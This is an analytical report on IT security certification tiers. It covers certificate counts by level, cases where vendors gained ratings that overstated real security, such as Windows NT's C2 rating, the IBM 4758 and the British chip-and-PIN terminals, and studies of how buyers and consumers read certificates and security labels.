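The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. The best counts of certified products come from jtsec, a Spanish evaluation laboratory whose software reads the official lists. Its *CC Statistics 2024* reports that 382 products were certified that year. About 1% were at EAL1, 9% at EAL2, 2% at EAL3, 16% at EAL4, 20% at EAL5 and 13% at EAL6, and a single product reached EAL7. Vendors certified the remaining 39% only against a protection profile, without an EAL.

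Nearly half the certificates were therefore at EAL4 or above, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vendors choose the lowest tier. But the pattern varies greatly between national schemes.

| Scheme | EAL1–3 | EAL4 | EAL5–7 | Profile, no EAL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 16 | 56 | 0 | 74 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 73 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 19 | 43 | 5 | 69 |
| Germany | 6 | 15 | 22 | 0 | 43 |
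| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 33 |
| All others | 36 | 11 | 4 | 39 | 90 |
| **Total** | **48** | **61** | **125** | **148** | **382** |

The French, Dutch and German schemes issued 121 of the 125 certificates at EAL5 or above. The American scheme issued no certificates with an EAL, because it had replaced the levels with profiles that have narrowly specified tests.

The split largely follows the type of product. Chips, smartcards and related devices account for about a third of all Common Criteria certificates ever issued, and vendors mostly certify them in Europe. In 2024 the most common profile in Europe was for security chips, with 43% of the products that met any profile. The most common was for network devices in North America (42%) and for printers and copiers in Asia and Australia (41%).

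Five makers of chips or smartcards (NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Thales) also obtained 128 of the 382 certificates. The high levels in the totals therefore reflect that industry more than IT vendors in general.

### Who picks the level?

Vendors often have less choice than the counts suggest. Of the 234 products with an EAL in 2024, 175 also met a protection profile, which normally sets a minimum level. When a bank or passport office asks for a product that meets the profile, it is also choosing the vendor's minimum level.

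But chip makers often go beyond that minimum. The usual profile for security chips requires EAL4 with some additions, but many chips are certified at EAL5+ or EAL6+. In May 2024, the French scheme certified some Samsung chips at EAL5+ and others at EAL6+, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* list.

A higher level does not always require a product to resist stronger attackers. Samsung's EAL5+ certificates include the standard's most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory assumes an attacker with high attack potential. EAL6 includes the same grade, and so does the EAL4+ certificate of a Spanish electronic passport on the list. Chip makers may want the more rigorous design work of EAL5 and EAL6 because their customers ask for it or because their rivals have it. This work may also cost them relatively little, since they can reuse designs and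 documents from one chip to the next.

Other entries on the list suggest that vendors buy certificates for particular groups of buyers, because some vendors paid to certify the same or nearly the same product twice instead of buying only the cheapest certificate. Fortinet certified version 6.2.7 of its firewall software twice in Canada, at EAL4+ in October 2021 and against a profile with no EAL three months later. Microsoft certified its database software, SQL Server 2022, in Spain at EAL4+ in September 2023, and a slightly newer version there at EAL2+ in May 2024.

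If each type of product has its own demanded level, the certificates for each type should cluster at one level. Chips roughly fit this, but data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, do not. Diodes on the list have certificates at EAL1, EAL2, EAL4+ and EAL7+. The Fort Fox diode has two, an EAL4+ from Singapore and an EAL7+ from the Netherlands. Diodes are simple, which probably makes the mathematical analysis for EAL7 affordable. Their buyers also seem to differ a good deal in which levels they will accept.

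### How the levels have shifted

The share of certificates at the middle levels has fallen. jtsec's *Common Criteria Certificate Statistics for 2018* gives the shares for all certificates up to that year, including expired ones, and these shares can be compared with the later figures.

| Period | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | Profile, no EAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years to 2018 | 3% | 23% | 16% | 30% | 15% | 2% | 10% |
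| 2020–2024 | 1% | 14% | 5% | 21% | 18% | 9% | 32% |
| 2024 | 1% | 9% | 2% | 16% | 20% | 13% | 39% |

In the first two decades, EAL4 was by far the most popular level. It was about the highest level a vendor could afford to reach with an existing product, as B1 had been in the Orange Book. EAL1 was never popular, despite its low cost.

The change was already visible in 2017 and 2018, when certificates at EAL2 fell from 91 to 55 and those against a profile alone rose from 79 to 88. In 2019 jtsec counted 56 at EAL2 and 135 against a profile with no EAL. Certificates at the much higher EAL6 rose from 27 in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Small changes from year to year mean little, because jtsec's totals differ between editions. It reported 295 certificates for 2018 in one edition and 332 in a later one.

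Vendors that moved from EAL2 to a profile did not necessarily move to a lower level of assurance. A profile with no EAL is outside the seven-level scale, and its tests may be more demanding than EAL2 for some kinds of product and less demanding for others. Counting these certificates as minimal, or leaving them out, can therefore greatly change where vendors appear to cluster.

The EU has since introduced a voluntary scheme, the EUCC, with two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)*. Neither level allows self-assessment. From March 2026 the older national schemes in the EU could no longer issue new certificates, as the evaluation company atsec explains. The two levels will therefore replace the French, Dutch and German columns of certificates by EAL. ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026) is the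 abstract of a talk given in Rome that September on whether the EUCC has changed the number of certificates or where vendors obtain them. It contains no figures.

### The recognition rule

A vendor that sells in many countries would like one certificate to count in all of them. According to the Common Criteria Portal, the governments that use the Common Criteria have agreed to recognise each other's certificates at EAL1 and EAL2. They recognise certificates up to EAL4 only if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, developed by an approved international group of specialists. Any other certificate at EAL3 or above counts abroad as EAL2.

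Suppose a firewall vendor pays for an EAL4 certificate in Germany without using a collaborative profile. German buyers can rely on the full EAL4 evaluation, but under the agreement an agency in Japan should treat the certificate as EAL2, so the vendor gains nothing there from having paid for the higher level. Within Europe, an older agreement recognises higher levels for some products, including smartcards, so chip makers have kept much of the benefit of certifying above EAL2.

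The rule dates from September 2014, with a transition period until September 2017. Before that, governments recognised certificates up to EAL4. If recognition was a major reason for choosing a level, EAL3 and EAL4 should have become less common after the change and EAL2 more common.

Only the first half of this happened. EAL3 made up 16% of all certificates up to 2018 but 5% in 2020–2024, and EAL4's share fell from 30% to 21%. EAL2 was the most common level in 2017, at 28%. That was above its long-run share and might reflect the rule. But it dropped to 19% the next year and to 9% by 2024, even though the rule favoured it. EAL5 and EAL6 grew, although outside Europe they gave vendors no more recognition than EAL2.

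This test is rough because the long-run figures mix years before and after the rule, and because the US moved to profiles at about the same time, which would also have drawn vendors away from EAL3 and EAL4. A better test would follow each level year by year from about 2010 to 2018 and separate chips from other products. On this evidence, the rule may have made the middle levels less attractive, but it didn't push vendors to settle at EAL2.

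### Schemes with a cheap bottom tier

Even EAL1 requires a laboratory evaluation. In several newer schemes, the bottom tier is much cheaper because applicants largely assess themselves. If vendors ever settle at the bottom tier, it is most likely to happen in these schemes.

Cyber Essentials is a British scheme that certifies organisations rather than products. At the basic tier, an organisation answers a questionnaire about five kinds of technical control, such as firewalls and software updates, and a certification body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls, but an assessor tests the organisation's systems. The two tiers differ only in how the controls are checked, so they come close to pure assurance levels. The government requires a certificate for some of its contracts.

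The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a similar registry called STAR. At Level 1, a cloud provider publishes its own answers to a standard questionnaire. At Level 2, an outside auditor examines the provider. Demand comes from customers rather than laws, so the share of providers that stop at Level 1 would be a good measure of how much customers care about the difference between the levels.

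Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme gives smart home devices one to four stars. The first two levels rest mainly on the developer's declarations. For the third, a laboratory analyses the device's software, and for the fourth it also tries to break into the device. Singapore made the first level compulsory for Wi-Fi routers in 2021 and left the scheme voluntary for most other devices. Routers should therefore cluster at the first level more than devices such as smart lights do.

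FIPS 140, the US standard for the parts of a product that encrypt data, differs in that a laboratory tests the product at all four levels. Higher levels require stronger protection against physical tampering. Federal agencies must use validated encryption for sensitive information. Many Level 1 certificates would be weak evidence that vendors do the minimum, because software alone cannot go beyond Level 2 in the current version of the standard.

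### Defence contractors and the self-assessment

The US Defense Department grades its contractors under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The required level depends on the information a contractor handles, so a firm cannot simply pick one. Level 1 requires 15 security controls, Level 2 requires 110 and Level 3 adds a further 24, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

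Under CMMC, contractors at Level 1 assess themselves every year. At Level 2, some assess themselves every three years and confirm each year that they still comply, according to the department's chief information office (DoD CIO). Others need an outside assessor for the same 110 requirements. The two Level 2 assessments therefore differ in assurance but not in what the contractor has to do, which makes CMMC unusually useful for this question.

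The department began asking for self-assessments in November 2025 and planned to ask for outside assessments at Level 2 from November 2026. According to a presentation relayed by the consultancy Elevate Consult, there were 896 final certificates and 36 conditional ones in February 2026, with another 110 assessments in progress. The department expected more than 76,000 contractors to need an outside assessment, according to Ancitus (2026), another consultancy. On these figures, about 1.2% had been certified.

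Ancitus also says preparation usually takes 12 to 14 months, which means many of the others were likely to miss the date. Both consultancies sell help with certification and have an interest in making contractors hurry, but their counts agree fairly well.

The low number fits the prediction that vendors wait for a legal minimum to take effect. It does not show that they were careless about the 110 requirements, since some may have met all of them and seen no reason to pay for an assessor before a contract required one. The US Small Business Administration estimates that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

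That cost was one of the main reasons the department suspended the outside assessments on July 13, 2026, and kept only the self-assessments, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026). The change lowered the minimum acceptable tier for tens of thousands of firms. A task force was to review the programme within 60 days. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, explains that contractors would need neither an outside assessment at Level 2 nor a government one at Level 3 unless the department restored the requirement or wrote a new one.

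MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a Redspin survey said they were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, even though the requirement for an outside assessment was paused. This suggests that many contractors may do more than the law demands. But Redspin sells CMMC services, and firms that answer its survey are probably more committed than the rest. Some may also have expected the requirement to return, or have had large customers that still insisted on a certificate. The number of new certificates in 2027 will be better evidence than firms' stated plans.

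Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors' self-assessment scores reached an all-time high in 2026, while the contractors doubted their accuracy. A count of Level 2 firms that mixed the two kinds of assessment would hide this problem.

### The lowest tier or the lowest acceptable one?

This table sets the schemes side by side. A dash means that there is no count by tier to compare.

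| Scheme | Number at each tier | Who checks | Who demands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, 1984–1998 | C1: 1; C2: 32; B1: 28; B2: 6; B3: 5; A1: 4 | US government evaluators | US agencies, with C2 as the minimum for national security information |
| Common Criteria, 2024 | EAL1–3: 48; EAL4: 61; EAL5: 75; EAL6: 49; EAL7: 1; profile only: 148 | A laboratory, under a certification body | Governments and buyers of chips and cards, often through a profile |
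| CMMC, February 2026 | Level 2 with an outside assessor: 932, including 36 conditional | The contractor, an outside assessor or the government, depending on the tier | US Defense Department |
| FIPS 140 | — | A laboratory and a government programme, at every level | US federal agencies |
| Singapore label | — | Mainly the developer at levels 1 and 2; a laboratory at levels 3 and 4 | The law for Wi-Fi routers; otherwise buyers |
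| Cyber Essentials | — | A reviewer of the answers; for Plus, an assessor who tests the systems | UK government, for some contracts |
| STAR | — | The cloud provider at Level 1; an auditor at Level 2 | Customers |

In the two schemes with full counts, vendors rarely chose the lowest tier. One Orange Book evaluation in 76 ended at C1, and about one Common Criteria certificate in a hundred is at EAL1. Few buyers had any use for either tier. A bottom tier therefore doesn't attract vendors just by being cheap, because buyers also have to accept it.

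The evidence that vendors take the lowest *acceptable* tier is better but incomplete. C2 evaluations increased after agencies had to use C2 systems, every American certificate in 2024 was of the one kind the American scheme favours, and few defence contractors paid for an outside assessment before they had to. The main exceptions are the vendors of B1 systems in the 1990s and of chips certified at EAL5 and EAL6. They went beyond the written minimum, although their customers may have expected more than the rules required. To find out, one would have to compare the level each buyer asked for in its tender with the level the vendor obtained.

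Counts also give every certificate the same weight, though one for a passport chip may cover millions of units and one for a data diode a few hundred. A company that certifies each new version of a product appears more often than one that certifies a single version and sells it for five years.

The largest gap in these figures is the vendors that do not appear. The Orange Book totals omit Digital Equipment's cancelled evaluation and every firm that looked at the cost and never applied. Those firms accepted having no certificate. Of these schemes, only CMMC has even a rough figure for how many organisations should be in it, and in February 2026 nearly 99% of them were missing from the count.

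## How have vendors gained a tier without the security it suggests?

Certificates at the same tier can involve very different examinations. Some vendors earned a high tier for only one part of a product, or for a setting in which few customers would use it. Others used the name of a scheme that had never certified them, or reported better results than they had achieved. Much of this was within the rules, so stricter enforcement alone would not have prevented it.

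### Windows NT without its floppy drive

In summer 1995, the US National Security Agency gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 the Orange Book's C2 rating, which required access controls and audit records.

A few months earlier, dozens of people at a Washington conference had watched a consultant bypass both protections. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports that he started a PC from a floppy disk instead of its hard drive, so Windows NT never ran. He then used commercial utilities to read, copy and delete protected files without leaving a trace.

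The NSA said that no system could get a C2 rating unless the software and hardware together prevented this. Windows NT had passed because the two Compaq computers in the evaluation had disabled floppy drives. (Anderson and Fuloria describe the evaluated machines as diskless workstations, but the head of Microsoft's certification team spoke only of floppy drives.)

The Orange Book programme rated software on particular hardware, so the restriction was legitimate. Microsoft's team leader said the company had done all it could in software, and that administrators had to control who could reach the floppy drive, the power switch and the case. Security experts replied that users of C2 systems rarely followed such cumbersome precautions.

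The rating also left out networking. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* says that evaluators had finished assessing Windows NT as a standalone system but were still examining its networking functions. Microsoft's support article *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* adds that the company left out some components to save time, not because they would have failed. The overview disclosed the networking gap, but it also promoted Windows NT as a network operating system and said that Microsoft's rival Novell could not claim "such a comprehensively secure environment".

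In 1998 Ed Curry, an engineer whose company had worked with Microsoft on the C2 evaluation, accused Microsoft of misleading the Defense Department about a newer version, Windows NT 4.0. Only version 3.5, with a particular set of updates, had the C2 rating. But according to Route Fifty's *Former Microsoft contractor Ed Curry says that the company deliberately misled government buyers* (1998), a page on Microsoft's website discussed the security of version 4.0 and then stated that Windows NT Server "has been certified at the C2 level".

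Microsoft replied that the passage referred to the older version and was badly worded, and it removed the claim. Curry maintained that the ambiguity was deliberate. He knew the evaluation well, though his company had since closed and he may have had a grievance. The narrow evaluation followed the rules, but the web page was misleading, whether or not anyone intended that.

Windows NT 4.0 earned its own C2 rating in December 1999. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) says the evaluation covered servers and workstations in six roles, both standalone and on a network. So evaluators could examine a realistic configuration, but buyers waited more than four years after the first rating for the result.

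### Certified hardware, uncertified software

The IBM 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140. It was a card, priced at about $4,000, that banks installed in a computer to protect their encryption keys. Its enclosure had a protective membrane and sensors for temperature and X-rays.

The card's hardware and built-in firmware were validated at Level 4, and its operating system at Level 3. A bank's programs used the card through financial software that ran on top of the operating system. IBM supplied that software free with the card, but it had no validation.

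In November 2001, the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* made public an attack on the card's financial software. Without opening the card's enclosure, a bank insider with the right permissions could use the software's own functions and a key-searching machine to copy every key the card could export. With one type of stolen key, a thief could calculate the PINs of thousands of customers from their account numbers.

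IBM answered that the method assumed a trusted insider who could run any program and copy information out of the bank, which it considered infeasible in a realistic system. It also said the card's certification was unaffected. The University of Cambridge researchers agreed about the certification, since they had not broken anything it covered. They estimated that three or four people in a bank might have the necessary access. IBM released a fix in February 2002, although the researchers say the company had known about this type of attack for almost a year before they published.

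The standard allowed IBM to validate the layers separately and leave one out. The researchers objected to the marketing, which in their view hid the missing validation behind the Level 4 rating. Only a very knowledgeable buyer would have seen what the rating covered. Anderson and Fuloria add that most of IBM's customers did not know, though they give no survey or count. IBM is therefore accused of letting a true statement mislead people, which is harder to prove than making a false one.

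A bank could reasonably object to IBM's defence too, because the strength of the card's enclosure matters much less if the card is secure only when every privileged insider is honest or closely watched.

### Friendly users and a closed network

In October 2002 Microsoft announced an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 and promoted it heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). This time the weakness was in the assumptions behind the certificate.

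The laboratory had evaluated Windows 2000 against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a public set of requirements for operating systems. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* quotes the profile's description of the intended users as "non-hostile and well-managed". The profile covers "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, but not determined attacks by hostile and well-funded outsiders. It also does not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

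TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) points out that a product that meets the profile is suitable for a network only if the whole network operates under the same constraints and management, which the internet does not. Shapiro, who researched secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, bluntly advised users to keep the computer off the internet, avoid email, and install software only if they trust its developer completely.

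The Common Criteria let evaluators take a profile's assumptions as given, so Microsoft broke no rule. It may not have had a better option, since Shapiro acknowledges that this was the most complete operating-system profile then available and that commercial Unix-based systems did no better. He was also developing a rival system, which he expected to reach EAL7. He overstates his case when he says that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, because EAL4 calls for source code and independent testing, at least in the current standard. His point about the profile doesn't depend on that claim, because even a thorough examination would have tested Windows only against casual misuse by friendly users.

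The profile's language made this easy to miss, because it also describes the intended environment as having a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, calls that word "very unfortunate" and blames a form of "grade inflation". He thinks people in the Common Criteria community tended to exaggerate slightly how effective the levels were because they feared assurance would seem impossibly difficult. That is one critic's explanation of their motives, but a buyer who reads "moderate risk" will probably imagine something worse than casual misuse by colleagues.

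Shapiro worked all of this out from the profile on the Common Criteria website, without needing a leak or a laboratory test.

### "Evaluated" but never certified

Microsoft and IBM overstated their ratings in marketing, but they had earned those ratings from the schemes they named. Some British card terminals carried the name of a scheme that had never certified them.

When a customer paid by card in a British shop, the card and the terminal exchanged the card's details and the PIN without encryption. A criminal who tapped this connection could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it to withdraw cash abroad. The terminal was therefore supposed to resist tampering. Under the banking industry's protection profile, tampering with a single terminal should cost an attacker at least $25,000.

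In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most popular PIN entry devices, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they had bought on eBay. To tap the connection, they needed "just a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire" and some ingenuity (quoted in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*). Recording and analysing the data required a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience of digital design.

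Visa had approved both terminals. APACS, the trade association of the British banks, had also approved the Ingenico model, which the industry described as "Common Criteria Evaluated". The terminal had no Common Criteria certificate, although the phrase suggests one. To get a certificate, the vendor would have had to submit the evaluation report to GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw the British scheme, and GCHQ would have published it. GCHQ had never dealt with the device, and APACS relied instead on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name.

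The Common Criteria standard is public, so anyone may use it to guide a private evaluation. According to Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the British government told researchers that one terminal's evaluation was not its concern because nobody had registered it. Suppliers could keep calling the terminal "CC evaluated" or even "CC approved", as long as they didn't say "certified". The government was best placed to object to these misleading descriptions, but it chose not to.

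Proper certification might not have caught the flaw. Visa's approval was genuine, and its evaluators missed or accepted the flaw. Anderson thinks no terminal could have met the profile. But if GCHQ had been involved, outsiders could have read the report and learned which laboratory to hold responsible.

The researchers warned the companies and agencies in November 2007, and the BBC broadcast the findings in February 2008. The banking industry argued that the attacks would not harm cardholders, but the researchers strongly disputed this. APACS would not revoke its approval, and the terminals stayed in use.

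Cardholders had the most to lose, though they had not chosen the terminal and could not read the report on it. Anderson and Fuloria say that banks relied on claims about the system's security when they refused to refund disputed payments, arguing that a correct PIN meant the customer had been careless or dishonest.

### Choosing a helpful laboratory

Under the Common Criteria, an applicant can choose any licensed laboratory, including one in another country. The best-documented case of this going wrong involves a government rather than a vendor.

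A tachograph records a lorry's speed and its driver's hours. In the late 1990s, European governments were arguing about a digital version to replace the paper one. Britain and Germany objected that the French proposals, which favoured French suppliers, were insecure. France then wrote a lenient protection profile that suited its industry and sent it to a British laboratory.

Anderson describes the laboratory as an army software company that knew nothing about smartcards, which were central to the design. It took the job anyway and approved the profile, unaware that the British government opposed it. Challenging a laboratory that the government had itself licensed would have damaged confidence in the whole scheme, so the government accepted the design. Eight years later, new tachographs that were less secure than the paper ones began to replace them.

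Anderson's account does not include the French side, and it doesn't prove that France expected a lenient evaluation from this laboratory. But it shows why a certificate can be hard to challenge once a licensed laboratory has done the work, even for a government that thinks the result is wrong.

Anderson's other example is a national medical database in Iceland, which most of the country's doctors opposed because of its risks to privacy. Its promoters hired a British laboratory to write a protection profile. According to Anderson, the laboratory restated the promoters' design and claims in Common Criteria language and left out weaknesses that critics had already documented and discussed on Icelandic television.

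Laboratories also have reason to please the agency that licenses them. Britain's health service once tested two encryption products, a Danish one that cost £3,000 and a British one that cost £100,000. The British product included key escrow, which gives a third party access to the keys and which GCHQ wanted. Anderson says that the Danish product worked and the British supplier delivered nothing usable, but that a licensed laboratory reported the opposite. He doesn't know whether GCHQ told the laboratory what to write or its staff guessed what GCHQ wanted. If he is right, having the government choose the evaluator would remove the laboratory's incentive to please the vendor but not its incentive to please the agency.

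The main deterrent to a lenient evaluation was that a laboratory could lose its licence. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost one, no matter how many flaws people later found in the products it had evaluated. On its own, this is weak evidence of poor discipline, because agencies might correct laboratories privately or reject bad work before issuing a certificate. But Anderson also saw no usable way for an outsider with solid evidence of incompetence or dishonesty to get a laboratory removed. A vendor that looked for the most lenient laboratory therefore ran little risk that the laboratory would later be discredited.

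### Scores and reports that nobody checked

A vendor that assesses itself doesn't need a lenient laboratory. The main safeguard is then the law against making false statements.

US defence contractors that handle sensitive information must score themselves against the 110 security requirements that also make up Level 2 of the CMMC programme. Scores run from −203 to 110. In January 2021 one contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told MORSECORP that the correct score was −142, but the company did not update it until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

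In another case, the US Justice Department alleged that the Georgia Institute of Technology submitted a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment instead of the systems that would handle defence information. The university's research corporation agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000 to settle the case. Georgia Tech denied the allegations, and the settlement did not establish liability.

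Windows NT's restricted scope was acceptable because evaluators had approved it and it was on record. The government complained that Georgia Tech's score did not describe any system that mattered to the contract. Both cases began with whistleblowers, who can sue on the government's behalf under the Act and receive a share of the money. Enforcement that depends on insiders will miss firms where nobody knows the score is wrong or nobody is willing to report it.

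An outside audit should solve this problem, but only if the auditor checks the evidence. Large customers often ask software companies for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company's security controls protect data. Unlike TRUSTe's seal, the report requires an independent examination.

The anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that these examinations were a pretence at many customers of Delve, an American startup that sells software to help companies pass audits. Delve allegedly gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, which the audit firms signed without independent checks. The writer says a leaked spreadsheet exposed the reports and an email then alerted several hundred customers.

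Delve denied the allegations when customers asked, and blamed jealous competitors, according to the same post. The accusations remain unproven. The writer works for a customer of Delve and knows the software first-hand, but has less direct knowledge of what the auditors did. Similar wording in many reports would not prove the accusations, since honest auditors also use templates. It would be much harder to explain innocently if Delve had written the conclusions before an auditor saw any evidence.

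If the post is accurate, the customer knowingly misled its own buyers about its security, even though Delve had also misled it about the audit. The writer says that Delve first offered a price of $15,000, then lowered it to $6,000 with a second certification and a penetration test included. A public page then listed the customer's security measures before the customer had done any of the work. The page mentioned a penetration test and a data-recovery exercise that, according to the writer, never took place. The customer also adopted security policies that it knew to be inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them.

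If the allegations are true, companies paid for an independent audit and received a self-assessment signed by an auditor. A count of SOC 2 reports would not distinguish them from companies that were actually examined.

### How far does publication excuse a narrow certificate?

Certification schemes have a reasonable defence against some of these complaints because they published the limits of their certificates. The British scheme's *Certified Product List* warned purchasers that evaluators might not have examined every security feature of a certified product and that a certificate might apply only to a restricted configuration, with details in the certification reports. A different operating system, different hardware or extra networking could expose weaknesses that were absent during the evaluation.

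This defence is fairly convincing for the Windows 2000 certificate. No evaluation can cover every use of an operating system, and a scheme that refused to certify restricted configurations might certify very few products. A buyer who read the profile could see that it was unsuitable for a computer on the internet. The defence also applies to the evaluations of Windows NT 3.5 and the IBM 4758, but it doesn't excuse their makers' advertising, which implied the opposite of the published limitations.

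It does not help with the payment terminals, because the evaluation report was secret. It also does not excuse a false score or an invented board meeting, since a reader can't tell from a document that its contents are untrue.

Even an honest and public document helps only those who can interpret it. Shapiro explained what the Windows profile meant in a few paragraphs, but he was a specialist in operating-system security. A purchasing officer comparing several products would have to know that each one had a profile and then work out what it meant.

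## What do buyers take a certificate's tier to mean?

A purchasing officer who sees "EAL4" in a brochure could take it to mean that the product is more secure than an EAL2 one, that a laboratory checked the vendor's claims more thoroughly, or just that the product has the certificate the tender requires.

The Common Criteria levels grade how thoroughly a product is checked. The committee that sets US policy for national security systems warned that a product's place on the official list "does not by itself mean that it is secure", according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO. Cyber Essentials also grades only the checking, whereas a higher level of FIPS 140 largely means stronger protection. The testing company UL grades smart devices from Bronze to Diamond, and each grade stands for particular security features, according to *Comparing the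 Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

Some schemes mix the two. Australia began piloting a voluntary label for smart devices in September 2026 (techpartner.news, *Australia launches voluntary cyber security labelling pilot for smart devices*, 2026). According to Information Age's *smart devices get cyber safety rating*, Level 1 requires basics such as unique passwords, and Level 2 adds further protections, namely secure communications and data storage. Level 3 adds evidence about how the maker works, confirming that it follows secure design practices.

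Purchasing rules lead buyers to treat certification as a yes-or-no requirement, regardless of tier, though no scheme intends its levels to be read that way. From July 2002, US agencies had to buy evaluated security products for national security systems, and a certificate from any of three programmes satisfied the rule. An officer who follows such a rule must first check that a certificate exists, and may well not go on to ask what it covers.

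### What professional buyers do with a level

The most detailed evidence on government buyers is old. For the Pentagon, Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006) examined the American Common Criteria programme in *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*. They held 45 interviews with people from government, vendors and the evaluation business. The most common remark, made 31 times, was that understanding an evaluation result took deep knowledge of evaluation practice and of the standard's "arcane terminology". Interviewees also said 15 times that people did not properly understand the concept of assurance.

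Larsen and colleagues concluded that many Defense Department buyers treated the certificate as a "check box", regardless of how much protection the product gave or whether it suited the job. This observation came up only seven times, in free-ranging interviews with people who had an interest in the subject, so we can't use the counts to estimate what share of buyers behaved this way.

In a GAO survey, 15 of 18 federal agencies reported benefits from evaluated products, and 11 of those said that having such products available helped them make purchasing decisions. These agencies may only have been meeting a requirement, since a list of eligible products makes any decision easier. But ten agencies had also bought evaluated products for systems where no rule required them, so they presumably thought a certificate was worth something in itself, although this doesn't show whether they looked at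 the level.

Buyers who chose a certified product to meet a requirement could end up with an outdated one. Ten of the 18 agencies told GAO that the listed products were not the most current versions. Kash's August 2007 editorial, *Faulty criteria*, described federal buyers as choosing between a certified product that was nearly obsolete and a newer one that nobody had tested.

Buyers could also avoid the choice. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* reported in October 2007 that the computer scientist Richard Smith, who had studied 860 evaluations, thought agencies could evade the requirement fairly easily. Smith also suggested to vendors that they probably would not want a higher EAL than their competitors had. This would have been poor advice if buyers had generally taken a higher level to mean better security and paid for it.

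More recent evidence comes from vendors describing their customers. *Organizational Views of NIST Cryptographic Standards and Testing and Validation Programs* (Haney, Theofanos and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews held in 2017 with 29 people about standards such as FIPS 140. The interviewees worked for organisations that build products with encryption, although *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes them as users trained in these standards. One participant said that customers asked for "FIPS" without mentioning any particular profile: "They just want to do FIPS." Another called the certificate a "checkmark" that vendors needed to compete in some markets, but thought it also led to a better product. An engineer at a large software company said the firm valued its certificate but saw no value "in going for any higher certification".

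These vendors had reasons to complain, since 12 of the 21 interviews included remarks about the time or money that certification took. Still, one would expect the comment about higher levels from a firm whose customers ask only whether it has a certificate.

There seem to be no comparable surveys of how buyers read SOC 2 reports or certificates for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing an organisation's information security. This is a serious gap, because companies now rely on these documents far more often than on Common Criteria certificates.

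### What shoppers make of security labels

Researchers have tested consumers much more carefully than professional buyers. For *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) recruited 3,000 British adults and dropped 82 who failed attention checks. Each participant made 20 imaginary shopping choices about devices such as security cameras and smart TVs, each time picking one of three products or none. The products differed in price, features and whether they had a security label.

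Each participant saw only one type of label. Some saw a grade from A to G, like those on energy labels. Others saw a pass-or-fail seal, or a label that listed facts, such as how long the maker would provide security updates and whether it shared personal data. The first column of figures compares the odds that a participant chose a labelled device with the odds for the same device without a label.

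| Label | Odds of choice, relative to no label | Easy to understand (1–7) | Makes comparison easy (1–7) | Participants' estimate of the chance of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 3.56 | 6.33 | 5.88 | 43% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 5.96 | 5.50 | 58% |
| Grade G | 0.84 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 63% |
| Pass-or-fail seal | 3.09 | 5.61 | 5.01 | 44% |
| Facts: long support, no data sharing | 5.21 | 6.22 | 5.78 | 51% |
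| Facts: short support, data sharing | 2.09 | 6.24 | 5.77 | 55% |

The seal had almost the same effect on choice as an A grade, and participants thought products with either label had a similar risk of being hacked. So shoppers apparently treat a seal as close to the top grade, even though it may only mean that the product met a minimum standard.

Products with a D label were also chosen much more often than products with no label. Even a label listing unattractive facts doubled the odds that a product was chosen. This matters for vendors deciding which tier to aim for, because a mediocre label brought a good part of the benefit of the best one. However, no participant saw an A next to a D, and the D would probably do worse in a shop that stocked both.

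A G, the lowest grade, seemed to put people off, although the effect was clearly significant only for security cameras. A maker that expects a G would therefore do better to leave the label off if it is optional. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) reports that Emami-Naeini recommended a mandatory label for this reason. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, by Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, describes a separate study with 180 participants.

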